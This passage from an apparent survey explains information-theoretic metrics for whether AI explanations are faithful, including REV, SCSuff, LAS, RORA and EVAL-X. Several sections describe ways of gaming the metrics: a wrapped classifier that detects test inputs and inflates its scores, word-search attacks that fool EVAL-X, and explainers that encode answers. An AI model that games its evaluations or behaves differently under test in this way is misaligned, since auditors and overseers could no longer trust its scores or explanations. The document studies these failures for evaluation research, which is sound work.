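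Relevance scores mostly reflected how much an explanation overlapped with the input in words and meaning. For free-text explanations, this overlap accounted for 57% and 60% of the variance in relevance with two of the three embedding models. Copying the input can therefore raise an explanation's relevance score. Informativeness was harder to interpret because its correlation with a language model's ratings of clarity and coherence was positive with one embedding model, absent with another and negative with the third.

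### When less information gives a better explanation

Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that the right type of information may matter as much as the amount. An earlier experiment supports this. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) proposed using mutual information to monitor the features an explanation method uses. If those features lose too much information about the model's output, an explanation based on them should become less faithful.

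The researchers examined a decision tree that uses measurements such as the distance between columns to identify which of 12 copyists wrote part of a twelfth-century Bible. A decision tree consists of explicit rules, so they could compare an explanation with how the tree actually decides. They used the attribution method LIME to explain one of the tree's decisions, with three versions of the ten measurements.

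| Measurements | Information about the original measurements | Information about the tree's output | LIME's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.80 | 0.49 | Matches the tree's rules |
| Three random ones replaced by a meaningless value | 3.70 | 0.51 | Counts some evidence in the wrong direction |
| Grouped into ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 | Closer to the rules than with the damaged measurements |

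The grouped measurements had the least information in both respects, but they gave a better explanation than the damaged ones. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that a lower value can accompany an inaccurate explanation but doesn't show *how* inaccurate it is.

A likely reason is that mutual information is an average over many inputs, while the explanation concerned a single one. On average, the damage barely changed how much information the measurements carried about the tree's output. The small rise from 0.49 to 0.51 must be estimation error, because damage cannot add information. But for this input, the damaged measurements included the distance between columns, which the tree had used. The experiment is a counterexample, so it does not show how often the problem occurs. It also measured the information in the features LIME received, not in the explanation LIME produced.

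An explanation can also carry a lot of information about the output and still omit what a reader needs. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove that a chain of thought can share information with the output without helping a reader detect a particular property of that output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

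### REV: looking for more than a restated answer

An explanation can carry a lot of information about an answer just by repeating it. "We denied your application because it did not qualify for approval" predicts the decision perfectly but gives no reason for it. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) tried to measure only what an explanation adds to such a restatement.

Their metric uses conditional V-information, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed to study what the layers of a language model encode. For an explanation R, an output Y and a baseline B, it is

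I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

The predictor receives the baseline in both terms and the explanation only in the second, so the difference measures what the explanation adds to the baseline. Scoring the two separately and subtracting the baseline's score from the explanation's would be simpler, but it would penalise an explanation for leaving out what the baseline already covers. Suppose approvals and denials are equally common, the baseline settles 80% of the cases, and the explanation settles only the other 20%. The baseline scores 0.8 bits and the explanation 0.2, so subtraction gives −0.6 bits. Together they settle every case and score 1 bit, so the conditional version gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits.

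REV applies this in four steps:

1. A language model turns the question and answer into a statement, b, which serves as the baseline. The question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator" become "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."
2. The researchers train two evaluators, both based on the language model T5 Large, to produce the answer. One of them, g′, sees only the baseline. The other, g, sees the baseline and an explanation. The training data consists of correct answers and explanations written by people.
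3. For each new question x with answer y and explanation r, they compare the evaluators' probabilities for the answer: REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y).
4. They average the scores over the test set.

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. If g gives it 0.8 with an explanation about cold slowing decay, the score is log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. If g gives it 0.1 with an explanation about drying mushrooms on a shelf, the score is −2.32 bits. The score for a single case can be negative even though the V-information that these scores estimate cannot, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains for the version without a baseline.

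Here are some scores from the paper, all for commonsense questions:

| Question and answer | Explanation | REV |
|---|---|---|
| How do dogs communicate? Bark. | A bark is a dog's sharp cry, and dogs are likely to use it with each other. | 2.11 |
| Same | "Bark is covering." | −4.37 |
| Where would you put a car near your house? Driveway. | A driveway is near the house, and a car can go there. | 0.48 |
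| Same | "Driveways are located in cars." | 0.43 |
| What happens if you do housework all day? Get tired. | Getting tired is likely if you do housework all day. | 1.36 |

The two explanations about dogs score as one would hope. The next pair shows that REV does not check facts, which Chen, Brahman and colleagues acknowledge. The last score is more troubling. The explanation only restates the question and answer, so it should have scored near zero, but it scored well above 0.79, the average for the dataset's human-written explanations.

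The design of the baseline may be partly responsible. Since the baseline already contains the answer, an explanation would give an ideal evaluator no further information. A positive score is possible only because g′ sometimes fails to identify which part of the statement was the answer. An explanation that repeats the answer may help g′ identify it, even if the explanation gives no reason for the answer.

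The same problem could explain why human-written explanations for a set of sentence pairs averaged only 0.075. Chen, Brahman and colleagues attribute the low average to formulaic explanations, such as "A implies B". But a baseline for these pairs might be "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", where "indicates" already reveals that the correct label is "entailment". Even an excellent explanation could then add little.

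### How REV compares with older metrics and human ratings

Chen, Brahman and colleagues compared REV with two metrics based on accuracy. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) trains a predictor on the explained model's outputs and measures how often an explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse. It averages separately over explanations that give away the answer and those that do not. Rationale quality (RQ) is similar but uses the correct answers instead of the model's outputs. Both metrics gave quite high scores to bare restatements, while REV gave them low ones.

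On the commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in this order:

| Source of the explanation | Mean REV |
|---|---|
| Person explaining the correct answer | 0.794 |
| T5 model explaining the correct answer | 0.781 |
| T5 model that answers first and then explains | 0.584 |
| T5 model that explains first and then answers | 0.560 |

Human ratings of explanations for 230 of the questions gave the same order, but LAS and RQ reversed the last two sources. Three people first judged whether each explanation justified the answer. If it did, they rated how much information it added beyond the question and answer, from none to enough.

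This is modest support for REV. It matches the human ranking better than the older metrics only because of how it orders one pair of sources, whose REV scores differ by just 0.024. The raters also answered a question very close to REV's definition, so their agreement with REV is evidence that it measures added information, but not that it measures faithfulness.

REV gives more detailed results for individual cases than LAS and RQ do. On 250 explanations by GPT-3, REV and human raters agreed 80% of the time about whether the explanation supported the answer. LAS gave 56% of these explanations a score of zero, and RQ gave 60% a zero, usually because the explanation didn't change whether the predictor was right. The choice of evaluator affects REV's scores, but four types of evaluator ranked the sources of explanations in the same order.

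### Support for an answer is not its cause

REV measures how strongly an explanation supports an answer. Its formula uses only the question, the answer and the explanation, and its evaluators are trained on human explanations of correct answers. If two models give the same answer and explanation, they get the same score, even if only one of them used the stated reason.

In the loan case, an evaluator trained on ordinary denial notices would probably treat "low income" as stronger support for a denial than "age 67". REV could then rank the unfaithful explanation above the faithful one.

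Tests on chains of thought confirm that models can easily write text that supports their answers, right or wrong. Chen, Brahman and colleagues applied REV to the reasoning of two older language models, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. GPT-3 was right on 77% of the questions and LaMDA on 59%, but their mean REV scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.99. Reasoning for right and wrong answers also had similar scores. REV cannot show whether the reasoning led the models to their answers.

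Other metrics of this type have the same limitation. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, measures how much a model's reasoning raises the log-probability of the correct answer. A separate, off-the-shelf model supplies the probabilities, so the score again measures how well the reasoning supports an answer.

We can learn more about the explained model from a low REV score than from a high one. One T5 model answered "desk" to a question about where to find several desk drawers, then explained that the drawers were likely to be in an office. This explanation had a REV score of −4.75. If the evaluator interpreted the explanation correctly, the explanation cannot be a full account of why the model answered "desk", unless the model drew a strange conclusion from it. A high score rules out this kind of mismatch, but the model may still not have used the reason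 it gave.

Training the evaluators on the explained model's own answers, including its mistakes, would connect the score to that model, because the evaluators would learn which explanations go with its decisions rather than which ones people find reasonable. But they might also learn to extract information from bad explanations. When Chen, Brahman and colleagues added noise to make a model's explanations degenerate, LAS responded less than the other metrics did. They suspect that its predictor had adapted to the degenerate explanations, since its training data came from the model under test.

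### Do other inputs with the same explanation get the same answer?

In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) wanted to test free-text explanations for sufficiency without first choosing a hint or bias to look for. Their metric, SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), uses the explained model itself as part of the test.

For a rationale, sufficiency concerns the other inputs that contain the same selected words. If they lead to the same output, the selected words are enough. A free-text explanation has no selected words to hold fixed, so Nguyen and colleagues consider all other inputs that *could have* the same explanation. The condition for a sufficient explanation is then

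p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x′) p(x′ | e)

The left side is the model's output distribution for the original input x. The right side is its average output distribution over the inputs x′ that fit the explanation e, weighted by how likely each input is. If the two sides match, knowing the explanation is as good as knowing the whole input for predicting the output.

In an earlier test described by DFKI, a German AI research centre, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) look for other inputs with matching explanations and check whether the outputs match too. Free-text explanations rarely match exactly, so using this approach on them requires another source of inputs.

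### Sufficiency depends on the inputs

The weights p(x′ | e) depend on which inputs the tester considers possible. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another, unless the model's output is the same for every input that fits the explanation.

Whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on the distribution of inputs. Suppose a bank model denies a 67-year-old with a low income but approves a 40-year-old with the same income, and the explanation for the denial is "low income". If the 67-year-old is the only possible applicant with a low income, the explanation is sufficient, because everyone it fits is denied. If both applicants are possible and equally likely, the explanation is insufficient, because the right side of the equation gives a 50% chance of denial, while the left side gives certain denial for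 the 67-year-old. The same argument works for any two inputs that fit an explanation but lead to different outputs. If no such pair exists, the explanation is sufficient under every distribution.

A sufficiency score therefore needs a stated distribution of inputs, just as a Shapley value needs a stated reference profile. Past applications would be a natural choice for a bank, but nobody knows the full range of inputs that a general-purpose language model could receive.

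### How SCSuff works

Nguyen and colleagues use the explained model itself to generate alternative inputs. The model first answers the original input and explains its answer. A new prompt then gives the model this explanation and asks for alternative inputs that would fit it. The model answers each of these, and the metric compares its output distributions for the original and alternative inputs.

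Suppose a language model denies the 67-year-old's application with a probability of 90% and explains that the applicant's income is low. When the tester asks for other applications that fit this explanation, the model writes ten, and its average probability of denial for them is 50%. The explanation has not captured everything that mattered. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common way to express the difference between two distributions, would put the gap at

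0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.

If the model had denied the new applications as consistently as the first, the gap would be zero.

This setting favours the model, which chooses the alternative inputs itself and so cannot fail merely because a tester picked strange cases or interpreted the explanation differently. Nguyen and colleagues still found that explanations were generally insufficient. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy and the entropy of its outputs. SCSuff's results matched those of tests with planted changes where such tests were possible.

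These findings are compatible with the more encouraging results on simulatability. Sufficiency requires the explanation to determine the model's output distribution, so an explanation that removes a third of a predictor's errors is useful but still insufficient. The weak relationship with size is also consistent with the finding that larger models in a family are more likely to mention the words that change their answers, because mentioning one influential word is easier than covering everything that affects the answer.

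Nguyen and colleagues could also use the model's internal state at the last word of its text to predict which explanations would have the highest and lowest scores. If this holds up, a developer could flag the worst explanations without generating alternative inputs every time. The result covers only the two extremes, so it is unclear how well the method would work for explanations in between.

### What a good or bad SCSuff score can mean

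A sufficient explanation could still get a bad score, for example if the model writes new inputs that don't fit it. If the explanation is "low income" and the model invents an applicant with a good salary, its approval of that applicant isn't evidence that the explanation was insufficient. People could check whether the new inputs fit, but this would reintroduce the human interpretation that SCSuff avoids.

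A good score can also mislead. If an explanation repeats the whole application, the model can only write near-copies, which will get the same decision. If the explanation says only that the application was denied, the model may write other applications that it would deny, so this leakage could also produce a good score.

The inputs a model invents may also differ from the ones it will receive. Suppose that when given "low income", the model invents only retired applicants. It then denies them all because of their age, and the explanation passes as sufficient. But many of the bank's real low-income applicants are young, and the model would approve them. Comparing the invented applications with real ones would reveal the difference, at least for tasks like lending, where real cases are available.

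Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation reflects the model's inner workings. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues object that such comparisons do not directly assess what the explanation says. If "age 67" contributed strongly to both a denial and its explanation, the contributions would match even if the explanation described the applicant's age as an advantage.

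The name "self-consistent sufficiency" is largely a concession to Parcalabescu and Frank's point. But unlike REV, SCSuff can give different scores to two models that write the same explanation for the same answer. If one uses income and the other uses age, their decisions on new applications from people with low incomes will usually differ. Like simulatability, though, SCSuff cannot distinguish between models that differ only in their internal calculations.

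*The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) defines "sufficiency" as an explanation's ability to justify the *correct* answer, though elsewhere the term can refer to the explained model's behaviour. By the paper's definition, an explanation that accurately reports why a model made a mistake would be insufficient.

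## How can an unfaithful explanation earn a high score?

A model reads short notes about pets and labels each one "cat" or "dog". The two labels are equally common, and every note begins with "The" and ends with "yesterday", as in "The animal purred at me yesterday". An explainer highlights the first word whenever the model says "cat" and the last word whenever it says "dog". Anyone who knows this pattern can tell the label from the highlights, so the highlights carry 1 bit of information about the label, the maximum possible. But both words appear in every note, so neither can explain why the model labelled one note "cat" and another "dog".

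Researchers call such an explanation "encoding" because the choice of words works as a code for the output. Encoding is a form of leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer without giving the reasons for it. A removal test would expose this explainer, since deleting "The" would not change the label. Scores that depend on a predictor trained on the explanations are most at risk, because the predictor can learn the code.

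### One feature is enough

L2X trains a selector to pick a rationale and a second network to predict the output from it. Because the two networks train together, they can learn a code in which the choice of features signals the output. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that such a code is optimal for some methods of this kind. Their lemma assumes that the input fully determines the output, that there are at least as many features as possible outputs, and that training penalises every extra feature selected. Under these conditions, the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input.

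In the code that the proof constructs, the selector works out the output from the whole input and reserves a different feature for each possible output, say the first word for "cat" and the last for "dog". It selects the feature reserved for that output, and the predictor uses only the feature's position, ignoring its value. The predictions are perfect, so selecting more features could only increase the penalty. If the input does not fully determine the output, different selections can stand for different probabilities.

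Jethani and colleagues found such a code when they trained L2X to identify handwritten digits from a single pixel. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, nearly as many as the 97.8% for a network that received whole images. No single pixel's brightness could distinguish ten digits that well, but the choice of pixel could, because choosing one of an image's 784 pixels can carry up to log₂ 784 = 9.6 bits and identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3.

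Their remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate evaluator that has no opportunity to learn the code. During training, a coin flip decides whether to keep or mask each feature, and the evaluator q learns to maximise

E[log q(y | m(x, r))], where each rᵢ is 0 or 1 with probability ½.

Here m(x, r) is the input x with feature i masked wherever rᵢ is 0. Because the coin flips are independent of the input, the positions of the remaining features carry no information about the output y, and the evaluator has to rely on their values. A perfectly trained evaluator gives the true probability of each output given any set of visible features. Given only "The" at the start of a pet note, it would assign "cat" a probability of 50%.

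When EVAL-X replaced L2X's own predictor, accuracy on the one-pixel explanations fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing. On chest X-rays labelled as showing a normal or enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, an explanation method that trains its selector against an evaluator like EVAL-X. EVAL-X classified digits with 86.7% accuracy from REAL-X's explanations, which used more pixels than L2X's.

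### Raising the scores on purpose

Removal tests catch the pet explainer, but someone who controls the model can defeat them. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this by exploiting the difference in appearance between a normal review and one with words missing. They wrapped a film-review classifier with a detector that recognised whether a text was a full review, a rationale on its own, or a review without its rationale. Full reviews went to the original classifier. If the text was a rationale for "positive", the wrapper reported a 100% probability of "positive", and if it was a review with that rationale removed, the wrapper reported 0%.

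The table gives the results on film reviews. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table uses the original definition, in which a low score is good.

| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
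| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's performance on full reviews stayed the same, and so did the explanations. But random words scored much higher on comprehensiveness in the wrapped model than LIME's words did in the original. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the original model was already 85.8% confident, on average, when it received only the rationale.

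The metrics are supposed to use a model's response to a damaged review as evidence of how it handles the full one. The wrapper changes how the model responds to damaged reviews but not how it handles full ones, so this evidence is worthless for the wrapped model. This is true even if we treat the wrapped model as a new model and accept that the scores correctly describe its loss of all confidence when the rationale is missing.

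Hsia and colleagues also beat EVAL-X in two ways. In the first, they used no information about the classifier except its label for each review, and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words highlighted, EVAL-X classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly, against 92.5% for the classifier itself. They had decided to treat a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so these explanations passed. With 100 words, EVAL-X reached 92.4%, but with one word it reached only 61.5%, which would have failed.

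The second way was to search each review for one word that made EVAL-X output the desired label. With direct access to EVAL-X, this search can match the classifier's accuracy exactly. To do this without access, the researchers trained several imitations of EVAL-X and chose which words to highlight by a vote among them. Explanations of 50 words or more then passed.

These two attacks reveal different problems. A word like "superb" is typical of positive reviews, so EVAL-X correctly counts it as evidence for the label, but it cannot detect whether the classifier used the word. Similarly, the bank's remarks about income predicted decisions that depended on age. The one-word attack instead exploits errors in the evaluator. A network trained on random masks will respond too strongly to some words, and a search can find them.

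### A definition of encoding

Hsia and colleagues call an explanation encoding if it depends on nothing but the predicted label. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, proposed a broader definition, based on a comparison of two probabilities. They treat a rationale as two pieces of information: which features the explainer selected, v, and the values of those features, a. Let E_v be 1 if the explainer selected v and 0 otherwise. An explanation method is encoding if, for some explanations that it gives with more than zero probability,

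P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

The right side is the probability of output y given only the values. The left side is also conditioned on the explainer's choice to show them. For the pet notes, the probability of "cat" is 50% given that the first word is "The", but 100% given that the explainer highlighted that word.

If an explanation is non-encoding, a reader who knows only the values it shows can predict the output as well as one who also knows why the explainer picked them. Puli and colleagues describe this property as "what you see is what you get". It rules out codes based on position and the less obvious fault of showing relevant evidence while hiding the feature that made it relevant.

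The following loan model is adapted from one of their examples. For employees, the decision follows salary 90% of the time, and for the self-employed it follows savings 90% of the time. Salary, savings and job type are independent, and each has two equally common values. The explainer shows the salary of every employee and the savings of every self-employed applicant, but never the job type. Among all applicants with a high salary, 70% are approved, because half of them are self-employed and their decisions depend on savings instead. Among those whose high salary the explainer shows, 90% are approved, because they are all employees. The explanation is therefore encoding, since the choice of figure reveals the job type, even though the explainer always shows the figure that mattered.

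Puli and colleagues found this pattern in explanations by Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film. The last sentence of each review either confirmed the order of the adjectives or gave an instruction to swap them. Llama 3 had to judge the sentiment about the film and select every word it had based its choice on. In one example, the day was "resplendent" and the film was "hollow". Llama 3 selected only "hollow" when the last sentence confirmed the order, and only "resplendent" when it reversed the adjectives. In more than 70% of the data, it selected the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right.

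A non-encoding explanation can still be unfaithful. If the bank's explainer showed every applicant's income and nothing else, its choice of feature would never vary, so that choice could not carry any information. The explanation would count as non-encoding even if the model used only age. The definition rules out encoding, but an explanation can still earn an undeserved score if the features it shows are correlated with the ones the model uses.

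### Can a score detect encoding?

Puli and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to an encoding explanation. A strong detector scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

Hooker and colleagues' test, which removes the top features and trains a new model on the rest, can completely miss an unfaithful explanation. In the loan example, removing the salary of every employee and the savings of every self-employed applicant leaves nothing that predicts the decision. The new model can only guess, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it omits job type.

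EVAL-X is a weak detector. If an explanation lets a perfect evaluator predict the output as well as the whole input would, the explanation cannot be encoding. This is compatible with the attacks on EVAL-X, which used an imperfect evaluator and counted scores somewhat below the maximum as a pass. But people usually want short explanations, and a short one may be unable to reach the maximum. In the loan example, the encoding explainer has an average log-probability of

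0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44.

Showing everyone's salary scores −0.61 and showing everyone's job type scores −0.69. Among explanations limited to one item, EVAL-X therefore prefers the encoding one.

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average information that E_v adds about y once the values are known)

The penalty has weight α. A non-encoding explanation has no penalty and always scores at least −H(y), which is −0.69 nats for two equally common outputs. A score below −H(y) is a sign of encoding.

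One test of this used images made of four patches. The colour of the left-hand patches determined which of two animal pictures on the right decided the label.

| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the picture that decides the label | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom picture | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the picture that decides the label | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
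| A patch whose position is a code for the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X scored the third explanation above the second, while STRIPE-X scored both encoding explanations below −0.69. REAL-X, which was designed to avoid encoding, gave the third kind of explanation on every image when it could select only one patch. Llama 3's explanations of the film reviews scored −2.78.

A large enough α will push any given encoding explanation's score below the threshold, but no single α works for all of them. Puli and colleagues used α = 20, which guarantees detection for a two-way decision only if the choice of features adds more than about 1/20 of a bit of information. A larger α would detect weaker encoding, but it would also magnify errors in the estimated penalty and could reject explanations that don't encode.

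### When the text gives away the answer

A free-text explanation such as "The answer is B because B is right" works like a code, since it gives away the answer. It has no selected features whose values a tester could examine separately, and Puli and colleagues leave free text to future work. Other work, such as REV, has tried to measure what a text contributes beyond the answer it gives away.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed LAS, one of the two older metrics tested against REV. It involves four steps:

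1. Train a predictor on the explained model's outputs. During training, randomly hide either the input or the explanation, so that the predictor learns to use each on its own.
2. For every case, have it predict the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
3. Put the case in the leaking group if the explanation alone was enough for a correct prediction, and otherwise in the non-leaking group.
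4. In each group, subtract the accuracy with the input alone from the accuracy with both. LAS is the plain average of the two differences.

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. These 90 raise the number of correct predictions from 63 to 90, a gain of 30 percentage points. The other 10 lower it from 6 to 5, a loss of 10 points. The overall gain is 26 points, but LAS is (30 − 10)/2 = 10.

The adjustment made a large difference on commonsense questions. The predictor was 92.3% accurate with explanations from a model that answered first and explained afterwards, compared with 90.1% with human explanations. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, while the human explanations had an LAS of 14.7. Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped the predictor, with a penalty for leakage. For the same model, this reduced the share of leaking explanations from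 85.6% to 75.2% and raised LAS to 3.1, though the rise was not statistically significant.

Equal weighting makes LAS unstable when one group is small. In the example, one more correct prediction among the 10 non-leaking cases would raise LAS by 5 points, but one among the leaking cases would raise it by only about 0.6. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that the averaging can fail when leakage is very frequent. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and LAS is undefined.

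The sorting is also unreliable. Three of the researchers took the predictor's place for 600 cases. Of the 214 explanations that the trained predictor had placed in the non-leaking group, they judged 87 to be leaking. LAS also still rewards leaking explanations within their own group, where a predictor that would otherwise have been wrong can copy the answer from the explanation.

### Teaching an evaluator to ignore giveaways

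In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) try to remove the effect of the leaking words. They first use a model to guess the correct answer from the explanation alone. They chose a small model because one too weak to follow an argument should depend mainly on giveaways such as "True". A feature attribution method then finds the words that these guesses depend on most across the whole dataset.

A language model then rewrites the flagged words to suit each possible answer. An explanation that ended "The answer is True" might now also have a version ending "The answer is False", but both versions keep the original correct answer in the training data. Finally, the researchers train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty if it relies on patterns that hold in some versions and not in others. The changed words no longer predict the answer, so the evaluator should learn to ignore them.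 The score for an explanation r is

RORA = log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x),

where p is this evaluator and p₀ is a second one that receives only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the metric on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. People had supplied relevant facts for each question, such as that humans can ride horses. A good metric should give the facts a high score, give nearly the same score when the answer is added to them, and give the answer alone a score near zero.

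| Metric | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with a larger evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Same evaluator as RORA, without its safeguards | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Only the two versions of RORA passed. Without the safeguards, an explanation that only stated the answer scored 0.673, close to the 0.69 nats of information in a balanced yes-or-no answer. On a set of multiple-choice questions where LAS was defined, the LAS score was 0.506 for the bare answer and 0.365 for the human explanations.

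RORA's scores also matched human ratings more closely than REV's. Raters judged whether explanations by four language models supported the answer and how much they added to it. The correlation with individual ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. But like REV, RORA measures how well a text supports an answer, not whether the model used the reasons in the text.

### When the reason reveals the answer

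A faithful explanation may be impossible to write without revealing the output. If the bank's model denies everyone over 65, then "the applicant is 67, and the model denies everyone over 65" is the true reason, and it also reveals the decision. Hase and colleagues say an explanation leaks when a predictor can infer the output from it. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% of the time on a set of sentence pairs. They state that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad. Many good reasons leak the output, as do empty restatements.

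LAS keeps such explanations and compares them with one another. RORA is more likely to discard real reasons. In quiz questions, the relevant facts change from one question to the next, so a word that predicts the answer across the whole dataset probably gives the answer away. But a bank gives the same few reasons thousands of times. If the bank decides cases by age, "over 65" will predict denial throughout the data. RORA's small model would probably flag the phrase, and the evaluator would learn to ignore the real reason for the denials.

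The strength of the penalty also affects the scores. When Jiang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 20, the scores for facts with and without the answer converged, as intended. Above 100, scores fell towards zero even for good explanations, because the evaluator had also stopped using their content. A developer who doesn't already know which explanations are good has no obvious way to tell how strong to make the penalty.

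The definition of encoding handles the age case better. Suppose an explainer always shows the applicant's age. The value "67" may predict the denial perfectly, but the explanation is non-encoding because the information comes from the value and not from the choice to show it.

### Accidents and incentives

Much leakage happens without anyone trying to raise a score. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) found it in SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, three of the most widely used attribution methods. These methods explain one output at a time and give low scores to features that count against it, so a rationale made of the top features contains one-sided evidence. In one example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the notes say that the patient "denies chest pain". If the rationale keeps "chest pain" but drops "denies", the chance appears to be 80%, which makes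 the output look more certain than it is.

The paper recommends choosing features that keep the probabilities of all outputs close to their values for the full input. "Denies" would then rank highly because leaving it out changes the estimate so much.

L2X's one-pixel code was neither a pure accident nor a deliberate trick. L2X's developers wanted it to select informative features, but the training objective rewarded a code just as much, and the networks learned one. EVAL-X, an independent evaluator, exposed the code easily because the code was not designed to fool it. The wrapped film-review classifier is harder to expose because its designers knew how the test worked.

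Hsia and colleagues argue that benchmarks exist to encourage people to raise their scores, so such efforts are not cheating and a higher score should require a real improvement. They conclude that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and EVAL-X are unsuitable as benchmarks, in line with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Their conclusion is convincing for a public leaderboard, or for a bank that has to satisfy a regulator. It matters less for a researcher testing an existing model that nobody built with the metric in mind.

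Keeping the evaluator secret gives an auditor only limited protection, because imitations of EVAL-X were good enough to find longer explanations that passed. Tests that use realistic inputs should be harder to game. A loan file with the age changed from 67 to 40 looks like any other file, so a wrapper could not easily detect that it was a test.

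## When do scores hit a ceiling?

The explainer that highlighted "The" for cats and "yesterday" for dogs scored 1 bit, the maximum for those labels, so a perfectly faithful explanation could only have tied with it. This is a ceiling effect, which means that scores at the maximum no longer separate better from worse. The ceiling can come from the decision being explained, the method that estimates the score, or progress in the models being tested.

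### The entropy of the decision

An explanation cannot remove more uncertainty about an output than there was to begin with, so its score in bits cannot exceed the output's entropy. The same score can therefore be close to the maximum for one decision and far below it for another.

| Decision | Entropy (maximum score) | What a score of 0.45 bits means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, split 99 to 1 | 0.081 bits | Impossible |
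| Yes or no, split 90 to 10 | 0.469 bits | 96% of the maximum |
| Yes or no, split 50 to 50 | 1 bit | 45% of the maximum |
| Ten equally likely classes | 3.32 bits | 14% of the maximum |

The ceiling affects comparisons between models as well as between tasks. If one bank's model denies half of all applicants and another bank's model denies a tenth, even a perfect explanation of the second model can't score above 0.469 bits.

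Dividing each score by the entropy puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but it hides how much information there was to convey. Suppose one model denies 1% of applicants and another denies 50%, and explanations remove half the uncertainty about each model's decisions. Both scores are 0.5, but over 1,000 files the explanations supply about 40 bits for the first model and 500 for the second. Small errors also matter more when the entropy is low. An error of 0.02 bits per file would move the first score by 25 percentage points and the second by 2. Normalised simulatability gain is similarly unstable when predictors have little room to improve.

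Dividing by the decision's entropy can also make a perfect explanation look mediocre. Suppose a language model denies half of the files with a probability of 90% and the other half with a probability of 10%. The decision has an entropy of 1 bit, but 0.469 bits of that is chance that nobody could predict from the file. An explanation based only on the file can therefore supply at most 0.531 bits, for a score of 53%. An explanation written after the decision can score higher, but only by revealing how the chance part turned out. Dividing by 0.531 instead would correct the scale, but to find that number the tester would have to run the model many times on each file.

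### The size of the batch

Yes-or-no decisions involve so little information that the task usually sets the ceiling. An explanation can share much more information with a long input, and then the estimator may set the ceiling. Zhu and Rudzicz measured this shared information with InfoNCE, in which a network matches inputs with explanations. For a batch of N pairs, the estimate is log N minus the network's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right input. Since p is at most 1, the loss is never negative, so the estimate is at most log N. For a batch of 64 pairs, the ceiling is ln 64 = 4.16 nats, or 6 bits.

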